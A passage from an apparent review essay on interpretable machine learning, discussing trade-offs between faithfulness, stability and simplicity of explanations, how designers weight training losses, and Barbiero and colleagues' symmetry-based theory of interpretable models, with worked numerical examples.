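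Subhash and colleagues describe SENN's gradient penalty inconsistently in their catalogue. They list it under complexity, because it measures how far the model is from a linear one, but later say it measures sensitivity to changes in the input.

### Faithfulness against stability on a curved function

Agreeing on definitions wouldn't remove every conflict. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, study explanations that give each input feature a weight. They consider four properties:

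- faithfulness: the weights match the function's slopes;
- robustness: similar inputs get similar weights;
- smoothness: similar features, such as neighbouring pixels, get similar weights;
- low complexity: the absolute values of the weights have a small sum.

They state that no explanation can maximise all four properties unless the function is linear. Perfect faithfulness requires the weights to equal the function's slopes, and perfect robustness requires the weights to be the same for every input. An explanation can meet even these two requirements only if the slopes are the same everywhere, as they are in a linear function.

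Take f(x) = x², and explain it at x = 0 and x = 1, where its slopes are 0 and 2. If the explanation gives the weights w₀ and w₁ at these points, the combined loss is

loss = w₀² + (w₁ − 2)² + k(w₀ − w₁)²

The first two terms measure unfaithfulness, and the last measures instability, weighted by k. The loss is lowest at w₀ = 2k/(2k + 1) and w₁ = (2k + 2)/(2k + 1).

| k | w₀ | w₁ | Unfaithfulness | Instability, before weighting |
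|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 1.58 | 0.05 |
| Very large | about 1 | about 1 | about 2 | about 0 |

These solutions lie on a Pareto front, where improving one loss always worsens another. None is mathematically better than the others. The weights (1, 1) match neither slope, but 1 is the average slope between the two points, so they correctly describe the effect of moving from 0 to 1.

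A linear function still doesn't satisfy all four properties. The function f(x) = 3x has a slope of 3 everywhere, so a weight of 3 is perfectly faithful and robust, but the complexity loss is lowest at a weight of 0. With these formulas, all four losses reach zero only if the function is constant.

Whether faithfulness and robustness conflict also depends on the formula for faithfulness. Tadesse and colleagues consider another version, which compares the weight times the input with the function's value. For x², a weight of 1 gives the right value at both 0 and 1, so the explanation (1, 1) is both perfectly faithful and perfectly robust. The two properties conflict again if the explanation must also cover x = 2, where the function's value is 4 and the weight has to be 2.

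Some explanations lose faithfulness without becoming more stable. SmoothGrad, a post-hoc method, averages a function's slopes over copies of the input with added random noise. More noise is meant to make the explanation more stable. But for f(x) = x³, whose slope is 3x², noise with variance δ² adds 3δ² to every weight, which makes the weights less accurate and leaves the differences between them unchanged. Tadesse and colleagues saw this in experiments with a three-feature version of the function. For an exponential function, changing the amount of noise could make both faithfulness and stability worse. Minimising the weighted sum directly, as in the x² example, covered the whole range of optimal trade-offs.

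*EVO-LRP* (2025) found much less conflict. It uses an evolutionary search to adjust the settings of layer-wise relevance propagation, a post-hoc method that traces a prediction back through the network. When the search optimised two of three properties (faithfulness, low sensitivity and sparseness) together, the scores were nearly the same as when it optimised one alone. This suggests the conflict can be small in practice, but a method with only a few adjustable settings may be unable to reach the extremes where the conflict would be large.

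Other proofs show that faithfulness conflicts with simplicity. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) defines a model's complexity as the length of the shortest program that computes it, and proves that any explanation simpler than the model must have some error. This is a formal version of Rudin's argument that a separate explanation has to be wrong somewhere. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) proves that an AI system and its explanation can't meet four conditions at once, including that people can interpret the explanation and that it is completely faithful. The paper concludes that in many cases one should give up complete faithfulness.

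### When training can change the function

These results apply directly to post-hoc explanation, where the function is fixed. A designer who trains the model can also change the function, for example by making it less curved. Subhash and colleagues note that a gradient describes a function completely only if the function has no curvature, so training for smoother gradients can improve both faithfulness and stability, though it may reduce accuracy.

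Suppose a model has to learn y = x² from three examples, at x = 0, 0.5 and 1, and has the form

f(x) = (1 − b)x + bx²

It fits the examples at 0 and 1 exactly for any b. Its slopes there are 1 − b and 1 + b, and these slopes are the explanation, so the explanation is always faithful. Training minimises the squared error at 0.5 plus k times the squared difference between the two slopes:

loss = (1 − b)²/16 + 4kb²

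| k | Best b | Slopes at 0 and 1 | Prediction at 0.5 (correct: 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 and 2 | 0.25 |
| 1/64 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.375 |
| 1/16 | 0.2 | 0.8 and 1.2 | 0.45 |
| Very large | about 0 | about 1 and 1 | about 0.5 |

Making the model more stable reduces its accuracy by an amount that depends on the data. Without the example at 0.5, the straight line f(x) = x would fit perfectly, and the model could be stable without losing accuracy. This may be why SENN's gradient penalty reduced accuracy so little on MNIST.

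A flexible network can also fit the training examples and reduce a stability penalty to zero without becoming stable. The function f(x) = x − 4x²(1 − x)² fits all three examples, and its slope is exactly 1 at each of them. A penalty that compares slopes only at the training examples would therefore be zero. But the slope is 0.25 at x = 0.25 and 1.75 at x = 0.75, so the explanation changes a lot between the examples.

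In FLINT, simplifying the interpreter can reduce output fidelity instead, or accuracy if the interpreter makes the final prediction.

Another conflict arises when the same data can produce several equally good models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) calls a ranking of features "stable" if it stays the same from one such model to another, not from one input to another. If two features carry the same information, and half of the models rely more on one and half on the other, any fixed ranking of the two is right for only half of the models. The paper proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete in such cases. A training loss that always led to the same model would avoid the problem, and need not reduce accuracy because the models are equally good.

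### How designers choose the weights

Adding losses with fixed weights is known as linear scalarisation, the term used in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*. The weights determine which trade-off the model is trained for, but designers often choose them by trial and error. Parekh and colleagues describe their settings for conciseness, diversity and the L1 penalty as "mostly heuristically chosen", though small changes made little difference. They reused their CIFAR-10 weights for CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes.

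*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports a more systematic search on CIFAR-10, with three training runs at each of four concept-loss weights (0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3). Smaller weights improved the class predictions and the response to corrected concepts, but the concept predictions became slightly worse at 0.1. The paper describes 0.1 to 0.3 as a good balance, though someone who cared most about accurate concepts could reasonably reject 0.1.

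Designers often set every loss weight to 1 by default. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) does this for its concept and leakage losses, but phases in the leakage loss gradually from zero so that it doesn't disrupt early concept learning. FLINT also introduces its losses in stages. Equal weights don't necessarily give the losses equal influence, because the size of each loss depends on how the designer writes it. For example, a penalty summed over 100 concepts is 100 times as large as the same penalty averaged over them.

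Designers can correct for such differences by measuring gradients. A loss's gradient lists its slopes with respect to the parameters, and the longer the gradient, the more the loss influences each training step. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) trains a concept bottleneck with five losses, three of which concern the image regions that serve as evidence for a concept. It sets a base weight for each of these three from the gradient lengths at the first step where that loss has an effect, then keeps the weight fixed. GradNorm, which *A Survey on Deep Multi-Task Learning in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes, balances gradient lengths so that no task falls far behind. These methods stop a loss from dominating because of its units. However, giving every property equal influence is also a design choice, and an auditor who needs faithfulness above all has no reason to prefer it.

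### Constraints and multi-objective training

A designer can instead set a limit, such as "at most five active concepts", and look for the most accurate model that meets it. *Position* (2025) argues for using constraints in place of fixed penalties in deep learning. A limit is easier to discuss than a penalty weight of 0.2 because it is in units that users understand. Parekh and colleagues came close to this by tuning a weight by hand to reach a target for output fidelity. Subhash and colleagues recommend maximising robustness subject to a limit on unfaithfulness, since an explanation that never changes is perfectly robust but useless.

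Constraints can also find compromises that a weighted sum misses. Suppose three models have the following losses.

| Model | Prediction loss | Interpretability loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0 | 1 |
| Interpretable | 1 | 0 |
| Compromise | 0.6 | 0.6 |

No choice of weights selects the compromise. When the two weights add up to 1, its weighted total is always 0.6, and at least one other model has a total of 0.5 or less. Limiting the interpretability loss to 0.6 does select the compromise, because it has the lowest prediction loss of the models allowed, but someone still has to choose that limit.

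Multi-objective methods treat the losses as separate goals. *Interpretability-Guided Bi-objective Optimization* (Fouladi and Rahmani, 2026) combines prediction loss with an interpretability loss based on which features should matter more than others, as specified by an expert or a larger model. For each pair of features, the interpretability loss is zero if the difference in their importance falls within a chosen range.

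At each training step, the method checks whether the two gradients conflict. Suppose the model has two parameters, and the gradients are (1, 0) for prediction and (−2, 1) for interpretability. Their plain average is (−0.5, 0.5). Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction to the combined gradient, so a small step using this average increases the prediction loss. The method instead removes from each gradient the part that lies along the other, which leaves (0.2, 0.4) and (0, 1), and then averages these.

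| Combined gradient | Change in prediction loss per unit of step size | Change in interpretability loss per unit of step size |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average: (−0.5, 0.5) | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| After removing the conflict: (0.1, 0.7) | −0.1 | −0.5 |

A small enough step now lowers both losses. Fouladi and Rahmani prove that, under standard assumptions, the method converges to a point where no small step can improve both. Every solution in the x² table is such a point, so the method provides no way to choose between them. If it started from either the perfectly faithful weights (0, 2) or the perfectly stable weights (1, 1), it would stop there.

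The method still requires the user to set a weight, λ, whose effect is hard to predict. A λ close to 1 favours prediction when the gradients agree but interpretability when they conflict, because the published formula then swaps the roles of the two objectives. Fouladi and Rahmani's main experiment uses λ = 0.5, where the swap makes no difference.

In that experiment, they trained linear models on 1,000 synthetic examples with ten features. Their method reduced the average squared error from 1,004 to 292, while the interpretability loss barely changed, from 0.0004 to 0.0005. They conclude that the interpretability loss helped training avoid a poor local minimum. But a linear model's squared error has no poor local minima, so the ordinary model had probably not finished training. Its interpretability loss was also almost zero from the start, so the experiment barely tests how the method handles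 a real conflict.

*Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) presents a method that produces a range of trade-offs using about as much compute as one ordinary training run. Its experiments include trade-offs between fairness and performance. Applied to interpretability losses, the method would let a designer see the available models before choosing one, instead of guessing the loss weights in advance. It requires splitting the network into modules, which may not suit every architecture.

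### Weights as a choice of properties

Leaving a property out of a design has the same effect as giving its loss a weight of zero. For example, FLINT has no stability loss, and SENN has no loss for using the whole set of concepts. Designers who agreed on a list of properties could still build very different models. Two designers might both want faithful and stable explanations of x², but one might choose k = 0 and the other a very large k. At x = 0, one explanation would imply that x has no effect, and the other that it has the same effect as everywhere else.

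Tadesse and colleagues want users to set the weight given to each property, because different tasks need different properties. This is practical for a fixed model, since an auditor and a doctor can get different explanations of the same prediction. In a model that is interpretable by design, these weights also affect the predictions. If the auditor and the doctor want different weights, the designer has to train two models, which may make different predictions for the same patient.

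## Attempts to derive one set of properties

Designers have to choose properties before they can weigh them against each other, and so far their lists differ. The table compares six designs. Its last column gives examples of properties that each design neither trains for nor guarantees, but that some of the others include.

| Design | Trained for through a loss | Built in | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
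| SENN | Stable coefficients, input reconstruction, few active concepts | The prediction is a weighted sum of a small number of concepts | Human-labelled concepts, use of the whole concept set |
| FLINT | Output fidelity, conciseness, diversity, input reconstruction | The interpreter's prediction is a weighted sum with fixed weights | Human-labelled concepts, a predictor that depends on the concepts |
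| Concept bottleneck | Agreement with human concept labels | The prediction depends only on the concept layer | Conciseness, diversity, stability, input reconstruction |
| ProtoPNet | Patches close to prototypes of the right class and far from the others, few links between prototypes and other classes | The prediction is a weighted sum of similarities to real image patches | Human-labelled concepts, input reconstruction |
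| Weight-sparse transformer | Nothing beyond prediction | Nearly all weights are zero | Human-labelled concepts, diversity, input reconstruction |
| Steerling-8B | Agreement with concept labels, reconstruction of the hidden state, independence of labelled and unlabelled concepts, response to steering | Each logit is an exact sum of contributions from concepts and a residual | Stability, diversity, reconstruction of the input itself |

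No property is in the loss column for more than half of the designs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call their requirements for SENN's concepts a "reasonable minimal set", and Parekh and colleagues also call FLINT's list minimal, but the two lists differ. There is more agreement about what to build in, since five of the designs can produce an answer by adding up weighted contributions. Within a single design, though, Koh and colleagues used a weighted sum to predict bird species from concepts but a small three-layer network to predict knee grades.

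Pietro Barbiero of IBM Research and a changing group of colleagues have tried to derive the properties from a definition of interpretability instead of choosing them one by one.

### From one test to four symmetries

*Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (Barbiero, Marra and colleagues, 2025) starts from a principle it calls inference equivariance. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero and colleagues), from later that year, uses this principle to define a model as interpretable to a user if the two reach the same results from the same inputs.

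Their example is a model that decides whether a digit is even, using one feature for "is a one" and another for "is red". A person can get an answer in words either by running the model and translating its output into a word such as "even", or by translating the features into words and working out the answer without the model. The model is interpretable to that person if both methods give the same answer for every input, and partly interpretable if they agree only for some inputs.

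This definition has three problems. First, there are too many inputs to check. A black-and-white image of 10 × 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. Barbiero and colleagues incorrectly describe this as more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is usually estimated at about 10⁸⁰. Second, a bad translation can spoil the comparison, for instance by describing both a zero and a one as "one". Third, someone may predict a model's answers without understanding how it reaches them.

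In January 2026, *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, a position paper by Barbiero and six others, added a requirement for each problem. A symmetry, in this sense, is a transformation that leaves some structure unchanged. The paper proposes four:

- inference equivariance, the original test;
- information invariance, which requires the model to compress the input into something much smaller that keeps all the information relevant to the task and discards the rest;
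- concept-closure invariance, which requires a translation to preserve which objects each word describes, so that "black" may become "noir" but not "un";
- structural invariance, which requires the model to have a form that the user can reason about.

The position paper treats several familiar properties as consequences of these four. It describes sparsity, modularity and completeness (the explanation contains enough to determine the prediction) as ways to achieve information invariance, and linearity as one form that might suit a particular user.

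### Three premises about a user

By June, the number of symmetries had dropped from four to three. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero and colleagues start with premises about the user, then turn each premise into a symmetry and each symmetry into a constraint that a designer can add to the loss or satisfy through the choice of architecture. The main version of the theory assumes that the user has a fixed vocabulary, a meaning for each word, and limited time or computing power.

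| Premise | Symmetry | Constraint | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model means the same by a word as the user does | A change that raises a concept for the user also raises it for the model | No pair of objects in the wrong order | Score each concept along a direction fitted to ranked examples |
| Predictions depend only on shared concepts | A change that leaves the concepts alone leaves the output alone | The output's slopes are combinations of the concepts' slopes | Compute the output from the concepts alone |
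| The user can follow how the model combines the concepts | Certain transformations, which depend on how the user reasons, leave the formula unchanged | For a user who thinks in straight lines, no curvature | Allow only formulas of that kind |

The June paper no longer lists compression as a requirement or the user's ability to predict the output as a separate symmetry. It keeps the other requirements but gives them new mathematics. The list is probably not final, since mostly the same people changed it this much in five months, and Barbiero and colleagues say they don't know whether the three symmetries are exhaustive.

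The name echoes the Standard Model of particle physics, and the paper describes training as a particle, representing the parameters, rolling through a landscape of losses. The paper does not use this analogy to choose the properties. Its training rule is gradient descent with a momentum coefficient of 1, which corresponds to a particle without friction. If followed exactly, the rule would make the parameters move back and forth across the minimum instead of settling there. Barbiero and colleagues trained their language models with AdamW, a standard method.

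### One derivation, with an apple

The clearest derivation starts from the second premise. Barbiero and colleagues imagine a model that recognises apples and shares the concept "round" with its user. Turning an apple upside down doesn't change how round it is. If the model's answer depends only on shared concepts, turning the apple can't change the answer.

For example, suppose the model describes an apple by its roundness, r, and its rotation in quarter-turns, t. The only concept is r, and the score for "apple" is f = 3r + 4t. Turning the apple upside down takes two quarter-turns, which raises the score by 8 without changing r, so this model breaks the symmetry.

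Checking every possible rotation would be slow, so the constraint uses slopes. The concept has slopes (1, 0) with respect to r and t, and the score has slopes (3, 4). The violation is the share of the score's squared slope that lies outside the directions in which concepts change:

violation = 1 − 3²/(3² + 4²) = 0.64

With several concepts and outputs, the formula becomes

violation = 1 − ‖Q_cᵀQ_f‖² / rank(∇f)

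Here Q_c and Q_f are sets of perpendicular unit vectors that span the slopes of the concepts and of the outputs, and the rank is the number of independent directions among the outputs' slopes. A score of f = 3r has a violation of 0, and f = 4t has a violation of 1. Barbiero and colleagues applied this measure to Steerling. Only a violation of 0 means the same in any units. Values between 0 and 1 depend on the units of the input. If t counted half-turns instead, the slopes would be (3, 8) and the same model's violation would be 0.88.

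Adding the violation to the loss discourages the model from using rotation. Alternatively, the architecture can compute the score from r alone, as f = F(r). By the chain rule, the slopes of f are then the slope of F multiplied by the slopes of r, so the violation is zero for every apple and every F. This architecture is a concept bottleneck, which Koh and colleagues had proposed six years earlier for practical reasons.

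When the constraints are part of the loss, the theory also specifies how to set their weights. Training minimises the total loss over the parameters and raises each constraint's weight for as long as the model violates that constraint. In principle, the designer does not have to choose how much accuracy to give up, because the weights rise until the constraints hold, even if accuracy falls. In the one experiment that varies a weight, however, Barbiero and colleagues set it by hand, at values from 0.00001 to 10.

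### The form of the computation

The third symmetry depends on which formulas the user can handle. For a user who thinks in linear formulas, the test is whether the average of a function's values at equal distances on either side of a point equals its value at that point. The function 3c + 1 passes at c = 2 because its values one unit away are 4 and 10, which average to 7, its value at 2. The function c² fails because its values one unit away are 1 and 9, which average to 5, while its value at 2 is 4. For very small distances, the test requires the second derivative to be zero. A loss can penalise the second derivative, and an architecture can meet the requirement by allowing only weighted sums.

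The test depends on the user, so the same model can be interpretable to one person and not to another. The January paper gives the example of a model that answers "yes" when exactly one of two conditions holds. No weighted sum behaves like this, so a student who reasons only in weighted sums can't follow the model, but a researcher who also thinks in functions with a bend can.

Stability has no symmetry of its own, but a weighted sum with fixed coefficients provides part of it, because similar inputs automatically get the same coefficients. SENN is a harder case. Barbiero and colleagues count its form as tractable because they allow the coefficients to depend on features that the concepts leave out, such as using one straight line for red apples and another for green ones. Because the coefficients can depend on those features, they also say that SENN's output doesn't depend only on its concepts.

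Both conclusions reverse when SENN's concepts are the columns of a table. The concepts then contain the whole input, so the output depends only on them. But the coefficients now change with the concepts, and the formula can be as nonlinear as any deep network. SENN's gradient penalty discourages this, so it approximates the third constraint for a user who thinks in terms of linear relationships.

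### Concept alignment and the gap it leaves for leakage

The first symmetry concerns what a concept means. If someone judges that an enlarged apple is bigger than the original, the model's score for "size" must also rise, by any amount. Barbiero and colleagues prefer this requirement to the usual concept loss, which trains the model to match annotators' exact scores, because those scores are often noisy.

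However, the constraint applies only to pairs that the user ranks differently. In the earlier brown-wing example, two bird species have equally brown wings, and a leaking model scores one at 0.7 and the other at 0.6. The user ranks the wings equally, so the scores don't violate the constraint. The prediction depends only on the concept score, so the model satisfies the second symmetry. The rule that separates the species, 100 × (score − 0.65), is a straight line, so the model also satisfies the third. A model can therefore meet all three constraints and still encode its answer in a concept score.

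Requiring equal scores for objects that the user rates equally would close this gap, but it would bring back some of the exact matching that Barbiero and colleagues wanted to avoid. In their language models, they limited leakage separately, by training the final layer on the true concepts.

### Why nobody has built in alignment at scale

Barbiero and colleagues compare dozens of published methods and find wide agreement on how to build in the second and third symmetries. Every concept-based model in the comparison relies on a loss for alignment. Some methods, such as linear models of tabular data, assume that their inputs already have the right meaning. Prototype models such as ProtoPNet at best let someone correct the meaning of a concept afterwards.

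A designer can guarantee dependence and form with algebra because both describe the model's formula. Alignment concerns a person's judgement, which the designer knows only for the objects that person has rated.

The proposed architecture uses such ratings. It takes pairs of objects that the user has ranked, subtracts the model's internal description of the lower-ranked object from that of the higher-ranked one, and looks for a single direction along which every difference is positive. For example, a small, a medium and a large apple might have the internal descriptions (0, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 1). The differences between neighbours in the ranking are then (2, 0) and (1, 1). If the size score is half the sum of the two numbers, both differences raise it by 1, and the apples score 0, 1 and 2.

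The published proof covers only the ranked pairs themselves, and only if no difference is a combination of the others. Including all the pairs among three ranked apples breaks that condition, because the difference between the smallest and the largest is the sum of the other two differences. Using only neighbours in the ranking avoids this, but a description with n numbers allows at most n independent differences, so one ranking can contain at most n + 1 apples.

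The proof doesn't apply to new apples. If the larger apples in the ranking were also redder, the direction might represent redness instead of size, and a large green apple could get a low score for size. So even building alignment into the architecture guarantees it only for the examples, much as training a loss to zero on them would.

Collecting the rankings also takes a lot of work, since a vocabulary the size of Steerling's would need more than 33,000 of them. Software generated the ordered examples of redness used to repair Moondream2, but it can't do the same for most words. The language model that Barbiero and colleagues designed to follow their own theory also learns its concepts through an ordinary loss on labels. They list efficient built-in alignment at scale as an open research question.

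### The controlled experiments

Barbiero and colleagues tested each symmetry on small artificial problems. They compared an ordinary network, the same network with the symmetry added to its loss as a constraint, and a version with the symmetry built into its architecture. They conclude that the loss constraint enforces a symmetry only approximately, and only for inputs similar to the training data, while an architecture can guarantee it for every input.

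The alignment experiment used a set of points with random concept scores. The ordinary network, trained to match these scores, had the lowest average error but put the most pairs in the wrong order. The loss reduced the number of wrong pairs, and the architecture reduced it further. Low error doesn't guarantee correct order, which is a good reason to measure order directly. If two objects have true scores of 1.0 and 1.1, predictions of 1.05 and 1.04 are very accurate but in the wrong order, while predictions of 2 and 3 are inaccurate but in the right order. But the experiment can't support the claim about every input, because it counted wrong pairs among the points that already had scores, and random scores have no pattern that could extend to new points.

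For dependence, they trained a concept and a prediction together on four points in a plane. The version with the extra loss applied the constraint only at (0.7, 0.8). After about 1,000 passes through the data, the violation there had fallen to roughly the level of the built-in version. Elsewhere, the prediction still changed in directions in which the concept stayed the same. In the built-in version, the two matched everywhere.

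The comparison favours the architecture, since there is no reason to expect a loss applied at one location to work elsewhere. Designers normally apply a loss to every training example, and the experiment doesn't show how well the property would then generalise to new inputs. The result for the architecture follows from the chain rule, so it needed no experiment.

To test the constraint on form, Barbiero and colleagues fitted noisy points from a curved function and varied the constraint's weight. A small weight allowed a flexible curve, and a large one brought the function close to the permitted form. The version with the constraint built in stayed within that form by construction. The experiment confirms that the weight works as a control, but the researchers don't report how much less accurate the simpler curves were.

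The conclusion therefore holds for dependence and form, where it follows from the algebra. For alignment, the proof and the experiment cover only examples that people have already rated.

### Sparsity, reconstruction and diversity

If the three symmetries fully defined interpretability, designers could drop several other properties, most prominently sparsity, or treat them as means to an end. Barbiero and colleagues object to the central place Rudin and colleagues give sparsity, and quote Rudin's remark that it is useful in some domains and not in others. In their own theory, they treat sparsity as one of several forms that might suit a user, alongside straight lines and piecewise constant rules.

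That is reasonable, since a radiologist may want all ten knee concepts. But a weighted sum of 33,000 concepts is also linear, and no one with limited time could follow it. Barbiero and colleagues themselves consider about 500 concepts difficult for a person to inspect. Assuming a user with limited time therefore seems to require a limit on the formula's length, which the linear constraint doesn't provide.

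Their formula for sparsity doesn't fill the gap either. It requires the output to stay the same when a particular concept changes, so the designer has to decide beforehand which concepts to exclude. FLINT's conciseness loss instead encourages the network to use few concepts for each input and lets the choice vary between inputs.

Input reconstruction isn't among the symmetries, and it conflicts with the January version. Suppose an image contains one bit of information about whether the animal is a cat or a dog and nine bits about the background. Information invariance requires the concepts to keep the relevant bit and drop the other nine, but a reconstruction loss penalises them for dropping any. Both SENN and FLINT include such a loss.

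The two requirements conflict less than they seem to, because they suit different situations. Parekh and colleagues had no labels, so they couldn't train for alignment directly and used reconstruction to make recognisable concepts more likely. A designer with good labels needs reconstruction less.

The three symmetries also don't require diversity. A model with a hundred unused concepts can satisfy all three, because concepts that never affect the output don't make any prediction harder to follow. FLINT needs the diversity loss because the model might otherwise rely on the same few concepts for every image. On this view, part of the disagreement over properties is about how to train without labels rather than what an explanation should be like.

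### The premises are still a choice

Barbiero and colleagues claim that their procedure is general, but not that their three premises are. They compare the premises to Euclid's postulates, because changing them gives a different theory that can be just as consistent. Their simplest example starts from the premise that a model's output must not depend on the order of its inputs. From this they derive a loss that penalises any difference between the outputs for (2, 3) and (3, 2), and an architecture that processes each input separately and adds up the results.

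The procedure restricts that premise so little that it needn't have anything to do with interpretability. Parekh and colleagues could start from the premise that a user should be able to picture the input from its concepts. The corresponding constraint would be that a decoder can rebuild the image, which would give FLINT's reconstruction loss. They could then use the theory to derive the consequences of this premise as readily as those of the other three, but not to decide whether to adopt it.

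The choice of premises also favours concept-based models, which several of the researchers have worked on for years. In their comparison, the methods that address every criterion, such as their own and Steerling, are all concept-based. Methods that look for structure inside trained networks do badly, partly because the user's vocabulary is fixed from the start, which leaves no place for unexpected findings such as Böhle and colleagues' watermark neurons.

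The position paper responds to a stronger objection from Kevin Murphy, a machine-learning textbook author, who wrote that there is no universal, mathematical definition of interpretability and never will be. It argues that one definition can cover users with different needs because three of its four symmetries refer explicitly to a human user. This answers Murphy on whether a single definition can be written, but the definition doesn't produce a standard set of losses, because two researchers with different users in mind can both apply it correctly and arrive at different lists of properties.

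Outside researchers don't seem to have published a test or rebuttal of the Standard Interpretable Model. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which appeared two months later, states its own five conditions.

### Catalogues, and criteria that follow from the use

Other researchers have collected properties instead of deriving them. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), Nauta, Trienes and colleagues reviewed how papers on explainable AI evaluate explanations and grouped the criteria under twelve properties. Six concern an explanation's content: correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity and covariate complexity. Three concern its presentation: compactness, composition and confidence. The last three concern the user: context, coherence and controllability.

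Some of these properties correspond to the symmetries. Correctness and completeness are close to the requirement that the output depend on the concepts, and continuity is another name for stability. Others, such as contrastivity, have no counterpart. An explanation is contrastive if it distinguishes one outcome from another, for example by showing why a bird is a crow and not a raven. A model can satisfy all three symmetries and still present its reasons without making this distinction.

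The catalogue covers more properties than the theory, but it doesn't specify which are essential or which to sacrifice when they conflict. It is more useful as a checklist for evaluation than as a guide to designing a training loss.

In *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim argued that the evaluation must match the claim and the intended use. They distinguish three levels of evidence: experts doing the real task, ordinary people doing a simplified one, and formal measures with no people involved. Formal measures cost the least, but they make sense mainly when earlier human studies have shown that they track something useful.

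Barbiero and colleagues credit Doshi-Velez and Kim with insisting that claims be testable, but object that they did not give a definition that anyone can test directly. They argue that once someone has fixed the premises, whether a model is interpretable is a mathematical question that needs no user study. In their view, user studies should inform the choice of premises and the presentation. They accept that a study could also refute the claim that people can predict a model's behaviour.

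The apartment-price experiments are a fair test of this division. A linear model with two familiar features and visible coefficients comes about as close as possible to meeting all three symmetries for someone who can multiply and add. People predicted this model's outputs best, as the theory implies, but in most of the experiments seeing the coefficients made them worse at correcting serious mistakes. The symmetries describe whether a user can follow a model, which is only one of the things people want from an explanation.

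The three premises also describe the user but not the task. In Nofshin and colleagues' experiment, the kind of explanation that helped most seemed to depend on the task, even though the participants came from the same pool. A premise about the participants' vocabulary can't explain that difference. Barbiero and colleagues' procedure would let them add the task as another premise. An auditor and a doctor would then get different constraints, as Doshi-Velez and Kim would expect. Researchers would still need experiments to find out which constraint helps with which task.
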